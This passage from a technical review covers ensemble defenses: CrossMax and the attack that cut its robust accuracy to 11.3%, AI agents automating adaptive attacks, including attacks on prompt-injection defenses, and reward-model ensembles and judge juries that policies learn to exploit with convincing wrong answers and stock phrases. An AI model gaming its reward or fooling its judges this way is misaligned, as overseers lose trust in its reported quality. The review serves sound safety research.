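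Fort and Lakshminarayanan also noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the network's inner layers still mostly represent a dog. They attached a simple classifier to each of several layers and used each one as a member of the ensemble. To make the ensemble give a wrong answer, an attacker would have to fool many layers in the same way.

The usual way to combine such members is to average their raw scores for each class, but then one member with an enormous score can decide the outcome. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took inspiration from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Their rule, CrossMax, has three steps:

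1. From each member's scores, subtract that member's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any member now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median across members, or the k-th highest score. The class with the largest result wins.

Suppose an attacker alters a photo of a dog so that member C gives "car" a huge score, while A and B still rank "dog" first. The table lists scores for dog, car and cat in that order.

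| | Raw scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 5, 2, 1 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −3, −1 |
| Member B | 4, 2, 1 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, −2, 0 |
| Member C | 1, 15, 0 | −14, 0, −15 | −14, 0, −12 |
| Combined | mean: 3.3, 6.3, 0.7 | | median: 0, −2, −1 |

The mean picks "car" because of member C alone. CrossMax picks "dog", and no score from C, however high, would change that.

With this design, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, with changes limited to 8 of the 256 brightness levels, or 0.031. The CIFAR-10 result was comparable with those of the three best models on a public leaderboard, and unlike those models, the defense did not need training on adversarial examples. CrossMax also seemed to help ordinary ensembles.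 With ten separately trained networks and a limit of 6 brightness levels, it gave 17 times the robust accuracy of the usual averaging.

Altering a blank image to raise the score for a given class produced recognizable features of that class instead of noise. This was another encouraging sign, because earlier researchers had seen the same result in classifiers that really were robust, and it suggested that the gradients were informative.

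### From 61.8% to 11.3%

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) looked for gradient masking before they built an attack. They plotted how the classifier's loss changed as they moved an image in two directions, one of which led to an adversarial example. The loss surface was full of sharp spikes where a gradient attack would get stuck. These spikes largely disappeared when the researchers held the random noise and shifts fixed.

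They also tested the attack from the original evaluation by replacing the network's last layer and retraining it so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. An effective attack should find one every time, but this attack did so only 60% of the time.

The network behind the 72% figure was not public, so Zhang and colleagues trained their own with the released code. Its robust accuracy against AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, in line with the code's documentation. They then improved the attack in stages, using 100 test images and averaging over ten runs.

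| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, but built against a version with a plain mean | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax during the attack. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that the defense was much easier to fool when it used a plain mean instead. This could have been because CrossMax provided real protection, in which case most images built against the plain-mean version should fail against the full defense. When they ran this test, the images fooled the full defense more often than images built against CrossMax directly, which means the direct attack had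 been missing adversarial examples.

The small table above shows how this can happen. Suppose the attacker wants the ensemble to answer "cat" and raises B's cat score from 1 to 2. A mean would raise the combined cat score, but CrossMax lowers it from −1 to −2, because B has the highest cat score after step 1, and step 2 subtracts that score from every member's cat score. The gradient therefore points away from the change that would make B answer "cat". Other progress has no effect on the combined scores. For example, moving A slightly closer to "car" changes neither the dog score nor the car score, because neither depends on A until A's car score exceeds B's.

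Taking a maximum across members does not always cause such trouble. The three combined detectors from 2017 also took a maximum, but the attack on them worked because lowering the strictest detector's output always helped the attacker. CrossMax lacks this property, and the defense's randomness made its gradients even noisier.

An aggregation rule can thus make an ensemble look much stronger than its members justify, since attacks may fail only because the rule interferes with the search. An attack on a simple average had already broken EMPIR's majority vote. Researchers could easily run a similar test on a reward-model ensemble that uses the minimum or a penalty for disagreement, by optimizing answers against the members' mean and then scoring them with the real rule. If many of these answers still score well, the rule was mostly making bad answers harder to find. If few do, the result is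 less conclusive, because a better search might still succeed. A rule that only disrupts gradients would do little for reward models anyway, since policies are usually trained without the reward model's gradients.

The first version of the attackers' evaluation also had a bug. It ran the attack in several stages and measured the permitted change in each stage from the output of the previous one, so the total permitted change grew with every stage. The altered images could end up ten times as far from the originals as the rules allowed. Stanislav Fort found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues corrected their results and thanked him. For the new version, they saved the altered images to disk and used a separate program to measure both the distortion and the defense's accuracy. They also added results from a team that had independently attacked the defense with a different method. That attack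 reduced the defense's accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100, close enough to Zhang and colleagues' numbers that another large bug seems unlikely.

The defense probably did add some robustness. It kept about 11% accuracy at a limit of 0.031 against a strong attack, while the ordinary ensemble that Pang and colleagues tested kept only 6.6% at the smaller limit of 0.02, even against a weak ten-step attack. The comparison is imprecise because the networks differed and 100 images give only a rough estimate. Zhang and colleagues described the remaining robustness as very small and pointed out that recognizable gradients had misled researchers before. ME-Net, another of the thirteen defenses from 2020, produced similarly interpretable changes and also had little robustness.

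### Can AI agents find these attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses. An attacker had to read the code, guess where the weakness was and write a new loss to exploit it. If that were still true, a designer who wanted a trustworthy evaluation would need an expert to attack every new ensemble.

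AI agents can now do part of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 working implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images and must write an attack that cuts the defense's accuracy to less than half its usual level. In the first round of tests, the best agent on the published defenses used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51. A later version of the paper (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defenses and that all agents combined broke 37%. On the simplified defenses, the figures were 79% and 87%.

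The agents worked in four stages, which show where they got stuck. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent got 31 of the 51 defenses to run in the required form and obtained usable gradients for 22. It then produced a working one-step attack on 13 and a full attack on 11. Some of the failures had little to do with adversarial examples. For instance, no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of TensorFlow. But when a defense had gradients that pointed in the wrong direction, the agent never found a way around them. In one case it replaced a step it could not differentiate with an invented gradient that returned the sum of the pixels.

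Breaking the ensembles in this section required this skill. The one agent with a recorded result against Ensemble Everything Everywhere reduced the defense's accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reduced it to 11.3%. Against the error-correcting codes, the best agent reduced accuracy from 89.0% to 62.9%, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to below 5%. A designer who relied on these agents in 2025 would have concluded that both defenses were fairly robust. But the attacks cost about $0.50 to $4 per defense, so running them is a cheap way to catch the simpler mistakes.

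Later work on language models suggests that automated attacks have since improved. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that expert humans still routinely beat automated attacks on language models, whereas the best attacks on image classifiers had long been written by a person and run by a computer. By March 2026, *Claudini* (2026) had used AI agents to invent attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) automated adaptive attacks on defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. These attacks got past most defenses that had held up well against static attacks, though a few defenses still gave real protection.

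## Ensembles of reward models under best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Ensembles of image classifiers lost most of their apparent robustness once attackers optimized against all the members together. In late 2023, two groups tested whether ensembles of reward models are more robust when a language model is optimized against them. Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ways of combining the scores could eliminate overoptimization. Two months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce overoptimization but do not eliminate it.

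### Five reward models and a synthetic standard

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design, in which a "gold" reward model takes the place of people. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and had learned from human preferences. The policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions for the gold model to compare. Most experiments used reward models with 44 million parameters, and some used 7 million or 1.3 billion.

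Human annotators typically agree on only 60% to 75% of such comparisons. To imitate this disagreement, Coste and colleagues made a second dataset in which they flipped a quarter of the gold model's choices.

Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same labels with the same settings. They differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. This is an easy way to build an ensemble, but it provides little diversity. Coste and colleagues combined the scores by their mean, by their minimum (which they called worst-case optimization), or by the mean minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimization).

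The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. All three rules ended about 30% above the average single reward model on the gold score when the labels were clean, and about 75% above it when they were noisy, though the paper's abstract gives the gain as up to 70%. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually declined with the mean but never with the two cautious rules.

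These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. Win rates are clearer. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter members, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice higher than a single model's about 58% of the time, whichever rule the ensemble used. With 1.3-billion-parameter members, the figure was 72% for the mean and 74% for the uncertainty-weighted rule.

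PPO was a harder test for the cautious rules, which still overoptimized after 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, though they had better gold scores than single reward models. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented overoptimization with almost no loss in score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final score. The ensemble therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before quality fell, and the penalty kept it within that distance.

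Coste and colleagues also extended one experiment to 10,000 steps with the small KL penalty. The gold score stayed stable, and they suggested that it would stay close to its best "no matter how far the model is optimized". That claim is too strong, because under a fixed penalty the policy eventually settles where the penalty for more KL divergence would outweigh any further gain in reward, and more steps then add little optimization. Weakening the penalty is a tougher test, and overoptimization returned when they removed the penalty entirely.

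Their measurements of disagreement help explain why the cautious rules worked. As the policy trained against the mean with noisy labels, the variance among members' scores grew about 2.5 times, but it grew only about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. The mean was evidently rewarding answers that some members overrated and others did not, which is the kind of error an ensemble can catch. A fifth member added little to the benefit of the first four.

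A developer could not have avoided overoptimization by picking the single reward model with the lowest validation loss. The model with the highest loss was one that did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did.

### Members from different pretraining runs

Reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model may inherit the same mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes early evidence from Gleave and Irving, who found in 2022 that disagreement within such an ensemble was only weakly related to its errors. They suspected that the members were too similar.

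Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Each run had its own random initialization and sample of web text. They then fine-tuned every model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A "pretrain ensemble" combined five reward models from different pretraining runs, and a "fine-tune ensemble" combined five from the same run.

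The experiments used three tasks. In the first, the policy summarized Reddit posts, and in the second, it replied to a user as a helpful assistant. The reward models for both tasks learned from human preferences. In the third, the policy summarized news articles, and the reward measured whether the article supported the summary.

Some aggregation rules need a correction before they make sense for reward models. Preference training only determines the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If one member adds 10 to all its scores for a prompt, its own ranking of the answers and the ranking by the ensemble mean stay the same, but that member may no longer affect the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that pulled the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

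The 25 reward models for each task and size varied in held-out accuracy by about one percentage point, but they often gave different answers the highest score. Given 16 summaries of a Reddit post, two 3-billion-parameter models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary 57% of the time, compared with 40% for two models from different runs.

The reward models also overrated the summaries they chose. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries, its average score rose from 0.67 for a random summary to 2.88 for the chosen one. Other models from the same pretraining run scored the chosen summaries at 2.63, which reduces the apparent gain by about 11%, and models from different runs scored them at 2.35, which reduces it by 24%. Models from the same run therefore missed more than half of the error that models from other runs revealed, and an ensemble whose members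 differ only in fine-tuning cannot detect that part.

A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preference data, evaluated the results. The table shows how often it scored the chosen answer above one from the unoptimized policy when the ensemble's scores were averaged.

| Task | Size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
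| | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Fine-tune ensembles added 1.4 to 2.6 points, and pretrain ensembles added 2.5 to 5.8. Using a larger reward model often helped more than ensembling. A single 770-million-parameter model beat an ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models on both tasks, although the ensemble had more parameters in total. However, the judge was a large T5 model, which may have favored reward models closer to its size.

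Reinforcement learning produced bigger differences. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for 20,000 steps at each of several KL penalty weights. These are the larger T5 model's scores for assistant replies when the reward came from 220-million-parameter models, again combined by the mean:

| KL penalty weight | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
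| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the ensembles made little difference. As the penalty weakened, quality under the single model fell first, and then quality under the fine-tune ensemble collapsed. Quality under the pretrain ensemble fell much less, but it was also below its peak at the weakest penalty. With pretrain ensembles of larger reward models, quality did not decline in this way on this measure. On the news task, both types of ensemble helped only slightly.

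The aggregation rule mattered less than it had for Coste and colleagues. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse. Cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. This is consistent with Coste and colleagues' results, since most of their ensemble members were even smaller and probably made larger individual errors.

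### Flaws that every member rewarded

Average scores can hide specific faults, so Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at how the trained policies had changed. They found five behaviors that pretrain ensembles of 770-million-parameter models did not prevent.

After training against the ensemble, about 50% of assistant replies were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they shared with the original post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries with more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both preferences. News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer specific claims that could contradict the source.

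Eisenstein and colleagues attributed this to the way ensembles measure uncertainty. Members tend to disagree about borderline cases similar to their training data. Far from that data, they may all extrapolate in the same way and agree on a wrong score, in which case penalizing disagreement has no effect.

The evidence is stronger for the change in summary length, which occurred when a policy trained against any of the five members individually, than for the rise in lists, which occurred with only three. A stricter rule than the mean might therefore have reduced the rise in lists. The statistics show that the policies moved far from the preference data, but they don't measure how much readers would have minded, because no people rated the outputs.

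### Why one group reported elimination

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions. Coste and colleagues did not eliminate overoptimization under PPO without a KL penalty. Their test was whether the score from a larger reward model eventually fell, and Eisenstein and colleagues' larger pretrain ensembles would mostly have passed it. Coste and colleagues were more optimistic even though they sampled far more answers in best-of-n, so the amount of sampling cannot explain the difference. It may come from what they counted as quality.

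Write h for an answer's quality according to people, g for its gold score and r_i for the score from member i. Each member's error with respect to people then has two parts:

r_i − h = (r_i − g) + (g − h)

Coste and colleagues could measure only the first part. The second is the gold model's own error, which every member learns from the labels. If the gold model overrates confident answers, all five members will tend to do the same. No aggregation rule will correct them, and the result will count as an improvement under the gold score.

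Eisenstein and colleagues' data offer some support for this hypothesis. They also compared answers from the same policies using a second evaluator, a large PaLM 2 model that had not been trained on the preference data. They found more overoptimization under reinforcement learning with this evaluator than with the T5 evaluator. They inferred that an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models can overestimate quality. Coste and colleagues' gold model was even more closely tied to the reward models in their study, because it had labeled the reward models' training data.

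The type of label error may also matter. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which favors no particular kind of answer. Human labelers also make systematic errors, and Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) note in *WARM* that labelers often fall back on simple criteria such as length, bullet points or politeness. Every ensemble member can learn the same shortcut, whereas random flips mostly make the members less reliable in different ways.

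Coste and colleagues published sample answers with a factual error that a gold score might miss. Two PPO policies, one trained with each cautious rule, were asked for the airport closest to Seattle. Both named Seattle-Tacoma, but one put it about 43 miles from the city and the other about 70. At least one distance must be wrong, yet the paper describes the cautious methods' answers as strong. A model this small might have invented distances without any reward training, so the example does not show that the ensemble caused the error.

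The gold model also appears to have detected obvious exploitation. It gave low scores to policies trained against single reward models, and some of these policies wrote very long, repetitive answers. It would also have detected shared errors in the first part of the equation, and with cautious rules and a small penalty there were too few of them to lower the gold score.

The two studies cannot settle the question because Coste and colleagues had no independent evaluator, and Eisenstein and colleagues had no synthetic labels to compare with human ones. The studies also used different models, tasks and training methods. The comparison between the T5 and PaLM 2 evaluators is also imperfect, since PaLM 2 has its own biases and the two models graded differently.

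Researchers could test this hypothesis directly by giving the gold model a known flaw, such as a bonus for length, and using it to label the training data. They could then score the trained policies with and without the flaw. If the hypothesis is right, an ensemble would appear to prevent overoptimization when the score includes the flaw, but fail to prevent it when the flaw is removed. It would also help to ask people to compare Coste and colleagues' policies at different stages of training.

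In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) analyze ensembles that average reward models drawn independently from a distribution of possible models. They prove that as the number of members n grows, the true quality of the optimized policy approaches that of a policy optimized against the average of all the possible models. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If that average matches true quality, a large ensemble gives nearly the same result as optimizing for true quality directly. If the average is biased, adding members brings the policy closer to the biased result. Using five members instead of one reduces the random part of the error to about 45% of its original size but leaves the shared part unchanged.

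The proof also shows why weak penalties are risky. The gap has an upper bound that contains the factor

exp(2R/λ) / λ

where R is the largest reward in absolute value and λ is the KL penalty weight. With R = 1 and λ = 0.1, this is about 5 billion. It is a worst case, and real errors should matter far less, but it means that the theorem guarantees very little for five members under a weak penalty. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not run experiments on ensembles.

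### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ordinary ensemble runs every member on every answer. Ramé and colleagues avoided this extra computation by averaging the members' weights to make a single reward model. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks usually produces a network that doesn't work, but models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network stay similar enough for the average to work. To make the members differ, Ramé and colleagues varied their training settings, the order of their data and the checkpoint from which fine-tuning began.

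Weight averaging also reduces the influence of features that only some runs learn more than score averaging does. In a simplified two-layer model, suppose that each training run learns to rely on a given feature of the text with probability p. Averaging many members' scores gives that feature a weight proportional to p. Averaging their weights gives it p², because the averaging scales the feature by p in each layer. A feature that one run in five learns therefore gets a weight of 0.04 instead of 0.2. But if every run relies on length, p is 1 and the weight stays at 1 either way. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that their method would probably reproduce such a bias.

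They tested it on Reddit summaries, using small PaLM models and labels from a larger one. A policy trained against the average of six reward models beat a policy trained against the most accurate single one in 79.4% of comparisons. The judge was the same large model that supplied the training labels, so this figure could hide shared errors, as could Coste and colleagues' gold score. Quality still collapsed eventually when measured by a separate reward model with different pretraining. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse further but did not raise peak quality.

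It is less clear how much better weight averaging is than an ordinary ensemble. Resource limits meant that Ramé and colleagues tested score averaging with only two members, and the policies trained that way began to exploit the reward early. Weight averaging also requires members with the same pretraining, which rules out the more diverse ensembles that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

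Fu and Xue (2026) merge parts of a single network in *UMM-RM*. They make eight copies, called experts, of certain layers in a language model. One expert processes every token, and a router chooses among the other seven for each token. After training the model on preferences, they average the experts to produce an ordinary reward model, giving the always-active expert 75% of the weight.

They compared the merged model with four-member ensembles and with three weight-averaged models, using a 1.1-billion-parameter base model and 3,000 PPO steps. When the router used four or six experts at a time, the merged model generally led to higher scores from a 13-billion-parameter gold model, though those scores still declined after their peak. Scoring with the merged model took about as long as with one ordinary reward model, whereas a four-member ensemble took four times as long.

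In direct comparisons graded by GPT-4.1 nano, the advantage over a simple ensemble was small. The six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons against the mean of four reward models, lost 17.6%, and tied the rest. The four-expert version lost more often than it won. The mean was harder to beat than the minimum or the uncertainty-weighted rule. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' findings better than Coste and colleagues'. In a separate accuracy test on assistant replies, the single-model baseline picked the preferred answer only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so it may have been a weak baseline.

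### Larger policies and longer training

All of these experiments used small models by current standards.

| Study | Policy | Reward models combined | Most answers in best-of-n | Longest reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | 1.4 billion parameters | 5, of up to 1.3 billion | 12,500 | 10,000 steps |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | 770 million, or a very small PaLM 2 | 5, of up to 3 billion | 64 | 20,000 steps |
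| Ramé and colleagues | Small PaLM | Up to 10 small PaLM models | 1,000 | More than 8,000 steps |
| Fu and Xue | 0.5 to 1.5 billion | 8 experts in one model | Not tested | 3,000 steps |

The step counts are not directly comparable because the studies used different algorithms, batch sizes and penalties. The policies in these studies wrote short answers or summaries, while developers now train much larger models to carry out long tasks with tools. A more capable policy can find flaws that these policies could not, but developers can also use more capable reward models. The experiments do not show which effect is larger.

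*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a newer test with a 4-billion-parameter policy that solved school mathematics problems. The policy and three models from other developers evaluated each solution, and the reward was the average log-probability they assigned to the word "Yes". These evaluators should differ more than reward models that vary only in their random seed. The known answers also allowed quality to be measured without a gold model. Accuracy improved at first, but with extended training it fell while the reward kept rising.

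The rule averaged the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities, which gives one strong objection a lot of weight. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, while averaging the logarithms is equivalent to using 0.29. But the policy was one of its own evaluators, and only the other three were frozen, so some of the rise in reward could have come from changes in how the policy judged its own work. An experiment with four frozen evaluators would separate that effect from errors that all the evaluators shared.

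## Juries of language-model judges used as the reward

A varied ensemble is easier to build from judges than from reward models, because a judge needs only a prompt. Models from different companies can grade the same answer without further training. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that a panel of smaller models from different families graded better than one large judge, at less than a seventh of the cost. But they used the panel only to evaluate models, so no policy was trained to maximize its scores.

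Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied policies that learn to satisfy their judges, first with one judge and then with a jury of three. All the judges were reference-free, meaning they were given the question and the proposed answer but not the correct answer.

### Training against one judge

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, was both policy and judge. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. It graded each answer from 0 to 1 and accepted those with a grade of at least 0.5. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same problem and trained the model with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. Zhou used the correct answers only to audit the results on 1,319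 separate test problems.

The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou kept the original model as a fixed judge and tested it on a sample of 128 problems, the share of wrong answers it accepted still rose from 65% to 89%, so a more lenient judge does not explain the rise in pass rate. Rewarding correct answers instead, with the same algorithm and data, raised accuracy by about three points and left the gap between pass rate and accuracy almost unchanged.

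Much of the final gap existed before training, when the judge passed 72% of answers but only 21% were right. Training widened the gap from 51 points to 74. Initial accuracy was low because Zhou had turned off the policy's thinking mode and made it answer in a fixed format. In another experiment, which allowed long reasoning on a related set of problems, the policy started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was only 9 points. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, because the pass rate cannot exceed 100%. A policy that is usually right therefore has little room to inflate its score, although the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers in that experiment.

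### A jury that only re-scores

Zhou next showed the answers from the main experiment to two judges that were not used in training, Llama-3.1-8B from Meta and Gemma-3-12B from Google. Together with Qwen3-4B, they formed a jury that accepted an answer only if all three judges did (the minimum rule). The table gives the results for one run. The last row is the product of the three judges' rates, which is how often the jury would accept a wrong answer if the judges' errors were independent.

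| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After | Correct answers accepted, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 90.6% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 75.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Jury of all three | 43.8% | 55.2% | 74.9% | 63.8% |
| Jury if errors were independent | 23.9% | 47.2% | | |

The jury accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% after it, while the policy's own judge accepted 65% and 91%. Nearly all of this advantage came from Llama. Adding the other two judges to Llama lowered the acceptance rate for wrong answers by about four percentage points before training and by less than two after it. By then, the jury accepted correct answers only slightly more often than wrong ones (64% against 55%). These post-training figures come from the jury's best run. Averaged over three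 runs, its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 44% to 65% during training.

The rise for Llama and Gemma is transfer, as in the image literature. The policy had learned to produce errors that one judge accepted, and Llama and Gemma, which were not used in training, also accepted them. Acceptance of wrong answers rose most for the training judge, by 25 points, compared with 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama.

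The last row of the table helps to explain why the jury got worse. Before training, independent errors would have given

0.651 × 0.480 × 0.764 = 0.239

but the measured rate was 0.438. After training, the product was

0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 0.472

and the measured rate was 0.552. In numbers of answers, the jury unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers after training, when independence predicted about 497. Zhou presents this excess as evidence that the judges share a blind spot. They do tend to accept the same wrong answers, but the excess was larger before training (20 points) than after it (8 points). Self-play therefore did not cause it.

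The excess shrank partly because its upper limit fell. A jury that requires unanimity cannot accept wrong answers more often than its strictest member does, which limits the excess to 24 points before training and just under 10 after it. The actual excess was about 83% of the limit both times, so relative to the maximum possible, the judges' errors overlapped about as much after training as before. But each judge accepted more wrong answers after training. If errors had been independent, this alone would have raised the jury's rate of accepting wrong answers by 23 points, twice the rise that Zhou measured.

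This kind of overlap is common even when no policy has been trained against the judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. Zhou found that three judges unanimously accepted 16% of an untrained policy's wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The jury was still useful, because its strictest member alone accepted 26%.

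### A jury as the reward

Re-scoring tests a jury on answers from a policy that was optimized for a different reward. This resembles a static attack, and the results on image classifiers give little reason to trust such tests. Zhou therefore also did three training runs with the jury's unanimous verdict as the reward, and checked each resulting policy on 128 problems.

The jury's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. The gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers fell from 36 points to 6. Acceptance of wrong answers also rose from 56% to 85% for Qwen3-14B, a fourth judge that was not part of the reward. Training against the single judge had raised that model's rate from 57% to 77%. The jury seems to have pushed the policy toward more widely convincing errors, although Zhou measured the two increases on different samples. Qwen3-14B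 is also a weak test of how far the errors spread, because it belongs to the same family as the policy and one of the jurors, and a judge from a fourth family would have been better.

There is no sign that the jury was a better reward than Llama, its strictest member, alone. On the 128-problem sample, the gap between pass rate and accuracy ended at about 40 points when Llama was the only judge and at 61 when the policy's own model was the judge. Zhou's figures imply a gap of roughly 45 points for the jury. The comparison is rough because each gap uses the verdicts of whichever judges supplied the reward.

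A majority vote can fail in the same way. Yue and Vance (2026) found in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* that a policy trained on the majority vote of five judges learned to refuse the same kind of question as one trained on a single judge.

In Zhou's experiments, training on the jury's reward never improved the policy's mathematics. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, training with four evaluators raised accuracy for a while. Their combined reward also rose more smoothly than a single evaluator's, as one would expect if averaging removed some of their individual noise. But accuracy still collapsed late in training, when the policy returned to patterns of text that most of the evaluators endorsed even when the solution was wrong. With a single evaluator, such patterns had included stock phrases about the answer being "the only logical conclusion" and many repetitions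 of the final answer.

Including some correct answers in a single evaluator's prompt worked better than adding three more evaluators. With answers for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable during extended training, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The policy could not distinguish the problems with known answers from the rest, so a stock phrase that worked on the rest would sometimes have lowered its reward. This remedy requires correct answers to at least some of the problems.

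### Why another voting rule would not help

Unanimity is the strictest rule for combining yes-or-no verdicts. Zhou proves that, under certain assumptions, a large class of rules must fail on the same answers as unanimity does.

Suppose every wrong answer has a level of plausibility s, and judge i accepts it with probability q_i(s). The proof makes three assumptions:

1. Each judge is at least as likely to accept a more plausible answer, so q_i(s) never falls as s rises.
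2. Once s is fixed, the judges' verdicts are independent.
3. The aggregation rule is monotone, meaning that changing one judge's verdict from "reject" to "accept" never makes the jury reject an answer it would have accepted. The rule also accepts whenever all judges do.

Let h(s) be the probability that the jury accepts a wrong answer of plausibility s. Then h(s) never falls as s rises, and

h(s) ≥ q_1(s) · q_2(s) · … · q_N(s)

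In the proof, each judge gets a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts when q_i(s) is at least that number. With these numbers fixed, raising s can change a judge's verdict only from "reject" to "accept", so under a monotone rule it can change the jury's decision only in that direction. The product on the right is the probability that all judges accept, in which case the jury accepts. If three judges each accept a very plausible error with probability 0.95, even a jury that requires unanimity accepts it 86% of the time, and a jury that decides by majority vote accepts it 99% of the time.

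The model also explains why the measured rates exceeded those expected from independent judges. If half of all wrong answers are plausible, and each judge accepts plausible ones with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1, then each judge accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. Three independent judges with that acceptance rate would unanimously accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but these three accept 36.5% because they all find the same answers plausible.

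The weak point is the first assumption, along with the idea that a single quantity s drives every judge. If one judge overrates confident wording and another overlooks arithmetic slips, there may be no common scale of plausibility, and a change that makes an answer more acceptable to one judge may make it less acceptable to the other. Under the proposition, the jury fails only on answers that every member has a high probability of accepting, but the proposition doesn't show that such answers exist for a particular jury or that a policy can find them. Llama still rejected 43% of the wrong answers in the re-scoring test, so in that run the policy often failed to satisfy every judge.

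The proposition does not cover one rule from the reward-model experiments, the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. This rule is not monotone, because raising one score can increase the penalty by more than it increases the mean. With λ = 2, scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.34, but scores of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.3 give only 0.32. The penalty helps against answers that one judge overrates, but not against errors that all the judges share.

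### Runs without exploitation, and larger models

Zhou repeated the single-judge experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no gain in accuracy, and acceptance of wrong answers rose from 54% to 75–82%. In the other two runs, neither rate rose. These runs differed from the first three only in random seed, so exploitation was likely in this setup but not certain. Training was short, with at most 96 optimization steps in each of two rounds, and with more steps the policy might have exploited the judge in the other two runs as well.

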